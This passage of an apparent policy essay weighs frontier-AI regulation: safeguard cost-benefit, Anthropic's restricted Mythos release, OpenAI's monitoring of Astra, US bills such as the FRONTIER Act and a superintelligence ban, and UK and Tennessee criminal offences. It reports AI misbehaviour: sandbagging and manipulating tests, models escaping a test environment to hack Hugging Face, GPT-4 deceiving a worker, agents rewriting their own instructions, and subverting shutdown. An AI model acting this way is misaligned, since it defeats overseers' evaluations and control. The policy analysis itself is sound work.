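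It makes sense to apply safeguards before a model is proven dangerous when they are cheap compared with the harm. If safeguards cost C and would prevent harm H from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/H. If, for illustration, C is $50 million and H is $10 billion, any probability above 0.5 per cent is enough. The same reasoning would not justify abandoning the model, because C would then include all the lost benefits of releasing it.

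Anthropic had in effect put the burden of proof on itself, since unless it could rule danger out, it had to act as if danger were present. But nobody outside the company could have enforced that burden, and Anthropic also judged the evidence.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers obtained similar tools.

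This decision did not follow from a published threshold. Even the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company relied on its own judgement about the danger. Another developer with the same test results could have released its model without breaking a threshold commitment.

Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn known weaknesses into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. These findings support some restriction, because many organisations take months to install patches, and an attacker who can exploit known flaws quickly can attack before they do. The findings give less support to fears that the model would find dangerous flaws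 that other tools would miss.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The earlier restriction therefore gave defenders and people working on safeguards about two months. A legal trigger designed around a permanent ban would not have allowed the June release.

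OpenAI does have thresholds for hacking, and on 7 August that year it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute used for the monitored work. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

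OpenAI took these steps partly because of the Hugging Face hack in July. It had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, but a model below that level can still do damage if it escapes. The threshold also depended on staff recognising the capability in time. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework.

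### How well tests predict real attacks

Several kinds of test come closer to the conditions of a real attack than exam questions do, and their results are mixed. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. The model clearly knew a lot, but the test did not measure how much a person with little training could do with its advice.

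Controlled trials directly measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Researchers randomly gave some members of each group access to GPT-4, and all participants completed written tasks about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

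The research group Active Site ran a randomised laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

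| Trial | What participants did | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Answered written questions | Baseline | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Wrote a plan | 25% average score | 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Active Site, 2026 | Worked in a laboratory | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

The laboratory result is the best evidence that written tests can overstate how much a model helps. A novice may read correct instructions and still contaminate a sample. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a task where 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical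 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI reported a year later that one of its newer models could give novices meaningful help. Results for novices don't show how much a model would help someone who has laboratory experience and lacks only one piece of knowledge. A threshold based on written tests is therefore likely to flag some models too early, while one based on laboratory trials would flag them late, because the trials take months and developers release new models more often than that.

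Hacking tests are closer to the harm than biology tests because the model does the same work in a test as in a real attack, without relying on a novice to handle samples in a lab. A computer can check whether the model has broken into a test system. Success in a test still does not guarantee success in a real attack, because staff at the target may notice the intrusion and respond.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. An attacker may spend weeks working out how best to prompt it, while a company's testers have a deadline before release. In METR's comparison, seven of the 12 policies addressed capability elicitation, the attempt to draw out a model's full ability. For most dangers, Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may put more effort into elicitation than it does. It makes an exception for automated AI research, where it thinks nobody is likely to try harder than Google and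 where it can also check whether AI is speeding up its own work.

A model may also perform below its ability because it recognises a test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it as a subject for further research. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so it would require stronger evidence once AI systems carry out much of the research behind their own safety assessments. Google DeepMind has a separate, lower threshold for models able to understand their situation and get round basic oversight. Unlike a driver's blood-alcohol level, such a model's score could fall because it notices the test, so a low score may be weak evidence of what it can do.

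### Voluntary federal reviews

The White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change after the Mythos announcement. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. A company could submit a model for review before release, but the order gave officials no power to block the release based on the results. The order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

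A voluntary review is a weak trigger, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline. It can still be useful if companies want the government's help testing for dangers that depend on classified knowledge. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's other steps since April had in practice created a licensing system. If so, companies faced the disadvantages of a licence without a statute specifying what they had to show to get one.

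### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly give officials the power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The provisions below come from the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

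The bill starts with compute. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those that exceed two financial thresholds over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Who checks its safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | The developer itself |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An independent auditor, every year |
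| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The auditor and a licensed verification organisation |

A large developer would have to publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and explains how it tests for them. A new office in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

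The power to intervene covers every frontier developer, whatever its size. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to an incident on the scale used in the state laws, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise in one of three ways:

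- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A dangerous capability is evidence for such a finding but is not enough for one. If a model could explain how to make a weapon but had safeguards that reliably stopped it from doing so, the Secretary might have no grounds for an order. The bill also allows a narrower order that restricts a model only for certain users, or only until specified safeguards are in place. Officials could therefore have imposed something like Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos without banning the model.

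The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days after a preliminary assessment, but would normally give the developer a chance to correct the problem first. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30. If both used all their time, officials would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. These deadlines protect a developer from being banned indefinitely because of an early, mistaken test.

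The bill deals well with one weakness of the European threshold. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape an order by distilling the model into a smaller one. But the Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and financial thresholds, not lower them. If an efficient new method produced a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, officials would have no power over it until Congress changed the law.

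Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully breaking one would be a crime. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. That would limit the kind of informal licensing the Center for American Progress describes.

The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. A revised version would not override stronger state laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

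### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to Transformer, the bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval from a Commerce Department regulator before releasing them, and the regulator would also set up evaluations. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer may release a model unless the Secretary makes a finding against it.

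| Measure | Who is covered | Who tests | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Companies that volunteer a new frontier model | Federal agencies | Nothing in the order |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers, with outside checks on the larger ones | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | Lack of approval |

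The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to have their models federally tested before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

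### Who has to prove what

The choice between these designs matters most for models whose danger is uncertain. Suppose developers want to release 20 models. After testing, a regulator thinks eight of them each have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, ten each have a 20 per cent chance, and two each have a 70 per cent chance. One law lets officials block a model if they can show it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Another lets a developer release a model only if the developer can show its chance of being dangerous is below 5 per cent.

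| | Officials must show danger | Developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models held back | 2 | 12 |
| Dangerous models held back, on average | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Harmless models held back, on average | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Dangerous models released, on average | 2.08 | 0.08 |

Moving the burden to the developer stops two additional dangerous models and delays eight additional harmless ones. If each delay costs society $200 million, the change is worthwhile when a dangerous model would cause more than $800 million of harm, which is less than the property damage the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. If the law instead kept the harmless models off the market permanently, at a cost of $5 billion each, a dangerous model would have to cause more than $20 billion of harm.

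The two rules differ only in how they treat the ten uncertain models. Better tests would move most of these models into one of the other groups, and the burden of proof would then matter much less. With the tests developers have now, the burden of proof may decide most of the difficult cases. Claude Opus 4 was a difficult case because Anthropic could not show that it was safely below the threshold, while a government that had to show it was dangerous would have had little evidence beyond the scores from a small planning trial.

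The FRONTIER Act sets a lower standard than the first rule in the example. To support an order, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" of a risk of catastrophe, which could be material at a probability well below 50 per cent. A court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary. Having to show that the risk is present or impending would be a greater obstacle, since a model may have a dangerous ability long before anyone tries to use it.

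Officials would also need information that developers hold. A start-up that had trained a model above the compute threshold but had little revenue would have neither an auditor nor a verification organisation. The Secretary could still issue an order against it but might not learn of the danger until after release, which would be too late if the start-up had published the model's weights. Requiring approval before release avoids this problem, though it does not prevent a model from escaping during testing.

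The burden of proof affects how hard companies look for danger. If officials must show that a model is dangerous, a developer can leave them with less evidence by running fewer tests. Ramakrishnan identifies the same perverse incentive in tort law. A developer that must show its model is safe has a reason to test, but also to choose tests the model will pass. An approval law therefore depends on someone other than the developer choosing the tests. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favours independent monitors inside the companies.

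Either approach needs an agency with enough skilled staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July bill does little to set up its new office, whose work would include licensing verification organisations, reviewing incident reports and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed check before release would have real force only if the government's testers could keep up with every frontier model. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

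An understaffed office would let dangerous models through unexamined if the law required it to prove that a model was dangerous. If the law instead required it to approve every model, it would delay harmless ones, unless a missed deadline counted as approval, in which case dangerous models would still get through.

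## Criminal offences for building a model: the United Kingdom and Tennessee

A training-practice ban applies earlier than a capability trigger, and legislators in two places have tried to enforce such bans with prison sentences. The UK Parliament has passed an offence of making or possessing an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images. A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to train AI to do any of eight things, from encouraging suicide to offering emotional support. Neither measure is limited to frontier models or uses a compute threshold, so a hobbyist with one computer could break either. But they show how legislators draft a ban on building a model for a particular purpose, and how much the ban's scope depends on the purpose they choose.

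### The British offence

British law already criminalised making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but not owning a model built to produce them. The UK government's *Child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. One web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

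Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a file of model weights on a laptop and a website that runs the model for paying customers. The images include realistic fakes and, outside Scotland, some drawings and cartoons.

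The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen is also guilty. The offence also covers what British citizens and companies do abroad.

An earlier draft, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, made it an offence to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator". Read literally, "adapt" might have covered only someone who altered a model that was already such a generator. The final text plainly covers a person who turns an ordinary model into one. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, described the changes as minor and clarifying (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

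The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. It takes effect on a day the Secretary of State appoints by regulations. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) already provides police with guidance on separate offences concerning "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

### What the maker and the owner must have known

The phrase "for use for creating" most naturally means that prosecutors must show that the maker meant the model to produce such images, though the Act does not use the word "intent" for people who make or adapt a model. This part of the offence therefore resembles an inchoate offence, but the maker need not plan to create any images personally.

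Possession is closer to a proxy offence, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner intended to use the model. An owner or supplier has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect. An owner also has a defence if they prove that somebody sent them the model unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Makers have neither defence, presumably because nobody adapts a model for this use without knowing it.

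English law already had ways to punish people who help with such crimes. Peters (2025), a guide from the law firm Olliers, lists two offences under a 2007 statute: intentionally encouraging or assisting a crime, and encouraging or assisting one while believing that someone will commit it. A seller who knew what customers wanted could be guilty of either. The new offence doesn't require prosecutors to prove the seller's state of mind, and it also covers people who only possess a model.

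The image-generator offence is easier to prove, and Parliament gave it a lower maximum penalty of five years. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also created an offence of running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, which carries up to ten years.

### Permission to test

A ban on making dangerous models can also prevent safety testing. In November 2025 Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images while examining a model, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. This risk gave companies a reason not to test whether their safeguards worked.

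The Act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers who investigate whether somebody made or adapted a model to produce illegal images, or who test whether a model could produce them. Testing matters more to mainstream developers, because an ordinary image model is not an illegal generator, but anyone who gets an abuse image out of one while testing it has made illegal material. The defence can therefore apply to the older offences of making and possessing images as well as to the new one.

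Authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw it. Breaking the conditions can be a crime, punishable by a fine. The government's first draft covered only tests for child abuse imagery. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes an expansion to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

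The power to create this defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only once regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The Act also has a general defence for anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and separate defences for the intelligence agencies and the online regulator, Ofcom. A safety researcher might rely on the general defence, but only after being charged. Authorisation is more useful because testers know they are protected before they begin.

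### Tennessee's eight forbidden purposes

Senator Becky Massey introduced Senate Bill 1493 in December 2025, with House Bill 1455 as its companion. LexBlog summarised the pair as making it a felony to train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. Those were only the first two of eight purposes in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), and most of the others have obvious lawful uses:

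| It would be a felony to knowingly train AI to | A harmless system this could cover |
|---|---|
| Encourage or support suicide | A model built to test whether a filter catches such messages |
| Encourage or support criminal homicide | A murderer in an interactive crime story |
| Provide emotional support, including in open-ended conversation | A chatbot that comforts someone after a bereavement |
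| Develop an emotional relationship or act as a companion | A companion for a housebound person |
| Act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional | A simulated doctor for medical students |
| Act as a sentient human, or converse so that a user feels a friendship could develop | A partner for practising French |
| Encourage users to isolate themselves from family, or to give it financial or other sensitive information | A tax assistant that asks for bank details |
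| Simulate a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms | A natural-sounding voice that reads to blind people |

Each offence would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison. People harmed by a violation could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. If 10,000 users of a chatbot had valid claims, the fixed sums alone would come to $1.5 billion. A court could have ordered the developer to stop operating the system until it was retrained.

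The bill excluded customer-service bots, video-game characters and simple voice assistants from its definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot", but the offence applied to all "artificial intelligence", a much broader term. Training a voice assistant to speak in a human voice could therefore have been a crime even if the assistant did not count as a chatbot.

Legislators dropped the training offence before the bill became law. On 23 April 2026 the Senate adopted one amendment and passed the bill 27 to 0. The House adopted another and passed it 88 to 0, and the Senate accepted the House's version 26 to 4. The governor signed it on 22 May. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026) describes the law as requiring TACIR, a state advisory commission, to study AI and report by 31 January 2027.

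Tennessee did pass a separate law on AI that poses as a qualified mental health professional. According to LexBlog, Senator Bo Watson worried during a hearing on the bill that the words "develops or deploys" could make developers liable in their own right. The law is still much narrower than one covering emotional support, because a chatbot can comfort a user without claiming to be a therapist.

### Whether the purpose has lawful uses

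The British offence covers building a model to generate abuse images, which nobody has a legitimate reason to do outside police work, intelligence work and testing. In Bystranowski and Mungan's terms, law-abiding people give up almost nothing, so the law can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a modest amount of harm.

Most of Tennessee's purposes fail this test. The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. Supporters could answer that lonely people can become dependent on companion chatbots, and that waiting for a suicide means acting too late. Those risks justify regulating, for example, how companies design companions for children, but they don't justify imprisoning someone for building a chatbot that consoles a widower.

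A ban on the first two purposes is easier to defend, but it would miss most of the danger. Few companies want their chatbot to encourage suicide. It is more likely that a company would train a chatbot to agree with its users, and that the chatbot would then agree with a suicidal user. Under Tennessee law, people act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause a result, so a company that had seen no warning signs would probably not be guilty, however careless it had been. It would more likely be liable for negligence.

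The bill also would have criminalised training but not supply, so a company that bought a finished companion model from a foreign developer and sold it in Tennessee would not have committed its offence. The British offence avoids this gap by covering makers, suppliers and owners.

### Proving what a model is for

Training data can be strong evidence of purpose, for example when police find abuse images and records showing that the suspect used them to fine-tune a model. But possessing those images is already a crime, so prosecutors have the least need for the new offence in such cases. Training data is weaker evidence when it is innocuous, as when a model adapted to reproduce a particular child's face was trained on ordinary holiday photographs. The weights also do not record the training data, so someone who deletes the data removes much of the evidence.

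Investigators can instead test the model, although its behaviour shows what it can do rather than why somebody made it. Suppose they examine 1,000 image models, of which 100 were built for illegal images and 900 are general models, some with weak safeguards. If a test flags 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, it will flag

(100 × 90%) + (900 × 10%) = 90 + 90 = 180 models

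and only half of them will have been built for the illegal use. Comparing a model with the version its maker started from is more informative, because a large change suggests that the maker did something to cause it. Even then, the maker may have wanted to remove every safeguard, for reasons unrelated to children.

The best evidence of a model's purpose may be what people said about it, such as in an advertisement, a file name, instructions for buyers or messages on a forum. For a company, the evidence may instead be in its training records. Developers often have staff or contractors rate a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Written instructions telling raters to favour affectionate replies would be good evidence that the company wanted an emotional companion. Investigators enforcing a ban on self-improving AI would need similar internal records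 to learn what a system was for.

### General models with a forbidden use

English law already uses the phrase "made or adapted for use" to define offensive weapons. A flick knife is made for injuring people, and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, so prosecutors must prove that the person carrying it intended to use it as a weapon. The image-generator offence has no equivalent rule based on intent, so someone who downloads a general image model planning to make abuse images does not commit it unless they adapt the model. They do break older laws as soon as they make an image.

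This is why the factsheet can state that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no exemption for developers, but a company that makes a general model has not made it for illegal images merely because a customer can misuse it. A harder case would be a company that sells a model for legal pornography, knows that many customers use it to create abuse images, and does nothing. Prosecutors could argue that later versions are partly "for" that use, but the Act does not specify whether an illegal purpose has to be the main one.

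Because the offence spares general models, it misses some dangerous ones. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. These figures measure how fast the harm is growing, but not the share that comes from specially adapted models. If general models become good enough that offenders no longer need to adapt them, the offence will cover less of the problem, much as limits on cold tablets covered less of methamphetamine production once producers had other ingredients.

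Tennessee's bill, by contrast, could have covered general models directly. Its definition of training included developing a large language model while knowing that someone would use it to teach an AI system. A company that licensed its model to a maker of companion apps might therefore have been liable along with its customer. Even a developer with no such customers knows that its general chatbot will hold open-ended conversations and that some users will find them comforting.

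### Free speech and fair warning

An American version of the British offence would face a constitutional obstacle. In October 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects a person who privately keeps AI-generated abuse images, provided that the images show no real person and never leave the home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that the judge followed precedents from 1969 and 2002 but seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider them. A defendant could argue that the right to keep such images extends to the model that made them.

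However, the ruling would not protect a person who sold such a model, and it gives little help to someone whose model reproduces a real child's face. British courts have no equivalent precedent. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows proportionate restrictions to prevent crime and protect other people.

Tennessee's bill was more exposed to a First Amendment challenge because it defined the crime largely by what a model would say. American courts usually uphold a law that singles out speech for its content only if it serves a compelling interest by narrow means. Preventing suicide is such an interest, but in 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court still struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it was not narrow enough, while upholding the ban on assisting it. A ban on emotional support would be much harder to justify.

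The state could reply that training a model is product design rather than speech. A federal judge in Florida gave that argument some support in May 2025 by declining, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But the argument is better suited to supporting a claim that a product was unsafe than to defending a criminal law that lists forbidden kinds of conversation.

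The bill also gave developers poor warning of what was illegal. One clause depended on whether "an individual would feel" able to form a friendship with the system, and users differ widely on this. Some might feel that way about a cheerful recipe assistant, while others would see it only as a source of recipes. Supporters could point to the word "knowingly", since American courts are more tolerant of vague wording when prosecutors must prove knowledge. But a developer can know exactly how it trained a chatbot without knowing whether a jury would find that the chatbot met the friendship test.

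The British wording is clearer because older statutes and court decisions already define the illegal images. Its least certain word is "facilitating". A program that sorts pictures or sharpens faces could help someone prepare training data, but it would be illegal only if it was made or adapted for that use. Writing ordinary photo software therefore carries little legal risk, though a programmer who wrote the same code for a forum of offenders could go to prison.

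## US bills against superintelligence and self-improving AI

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. It would also ban any system that shows one of six warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Unlike the British image-generator offence, which depends on what somebody made a model for, the bill depends on what a system can do, so a developer with an innocent purpose could still break it.

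### What S. 5493 would forbid

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A court applying the comparison with humans would need to know which tasks and which humans to use. Suppose an evaluator picks 100 mental tasks, and a system beats the average adult at 80 but the leading expert at only 30. The system is superintelligent only if the standard is the average adult. The definition based on destroying humanity avoids that problem, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

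Small changes in wording can change which systems a ban covers. The definition in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which came out before the bill, also covered systems that only match human performance. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman was right, Astra might have been illegal at release under the summary's definition.

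The list of precursor characteristics is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence. The magazine Reason reports that the bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Together, the two articles cover five of the six. The release summary also mentions subverting shutdown commands, but as an example of a dangerous capability that the new department should have developers remove.

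Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the listed traits. Deployment includes a company's internal use, so the ban would cover unreleased models, which the European rules may miss. The ban on possession could also affect people who never built anything, such as a student who downloads a powerful model's published weights.

Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a person could be guilty without intending to build a forbidden system. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for the British image-generator offence. According to the release summary, the penalties also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the bans, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

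The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold the European Union uses. But American developers would have to stop work on any system above it, even one well behind the frontier.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, so its length would depend partly on whether Congress gave the department enough money to hire. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release.

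### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that the companies' own leaders have admitted they are losing control of the technology, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. He compares them to drivers approaching a cliff, who should brake instead of just easing off the accelerator. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democracy and the financial system.

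Casar objects to letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They currently make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he told reporters "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

Some people inside the industry agree with them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, said the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Such statements show that some people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, though they do not show how common this view is among AI developers.

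The sponsors say that a 20-year sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for a system that could destroy humanity. It is weaker for the precursor traits, because a bomb has no peaceful use, but a model that speeds up AI research may also write hospital software. The traits are also two steps from the harm, since a system with one of them may never lead to superintelligence, and a superintelligence may never cause a catastrophe. If each step had, for illustration, a 20 per cent chance, only one in 25 such systems would lead to catastrophe. Someone who expects human extinction may still think a ban worthwhile at those odds, but it would be hard to say that the developers of the other 24 deserved prison.

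Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Whether current systems already have the traits

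In Reason, Del Schlangen argues that S. 5493 would outlaw the models that leading laboratories have now. The argument rests on the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, and a model with either one would be outlawed.

A press release is not a finding about any particular model, and prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant's system had the trait. But for hacking, at least, they would have good evidence. The other traits vary both in how clearly current systems show them and in how much harmless software they describe:

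| Trait | Evidence from AI systems so far | Harmless software with a similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | A program that looks for weaknesses in its owner's network |
| Helping to design weapons | OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could give novices meaningful help; a laboratory trial of older models found no clear benefit | A system that helps vaccine researchers study a virus |
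| Deceiving humans | In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told an online worker that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a test meant to block bots | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite their standing instructions and build themselves new tools | A spam filter that retrains itself on each day's email |

Deception and self-modification are the least useful of these as warning signs. GPT-4 arguably showed deception three years before anyone introduced the bill, although researchers carried out some of the steps in its test. It is now far behind the frontier. Any model that writes fluent text can write a convincing lie. A law could instead cover only models that deceive their supervisors, without instructions to do so, in order to avoid correction. That would exclude the poker program and relate more directly to the danger of losing control.

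The sponsors could accept Schlangen's conclusion, since they believe that current models are already dangerous. But the rest of their bill would then be hard to understand, because the department is supposed to grant charters and approve advanced systems after the pause. If nearly every advanced system has a forbidden trait, the department will have almost nothing to approve, and the temporary pause will in practice be permanent.

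One option is to remove the dangerous abilities, which the department would supervise, according to the release summary. But this is difficult to do without also removing useful ones. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a company's software understands the flaw well enough to help attack it. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the ability in place. A criminal case could depend on whether such a model still "displays" the trait. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

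A ban on possession could also stop the testing that reveals these traits. Outside evaluators and safety engineers need access to models that may be able to hack or deceive. British law provides for authorised testers for this reason, and an American ban would need a similar provision.

### What "could lead to" covers

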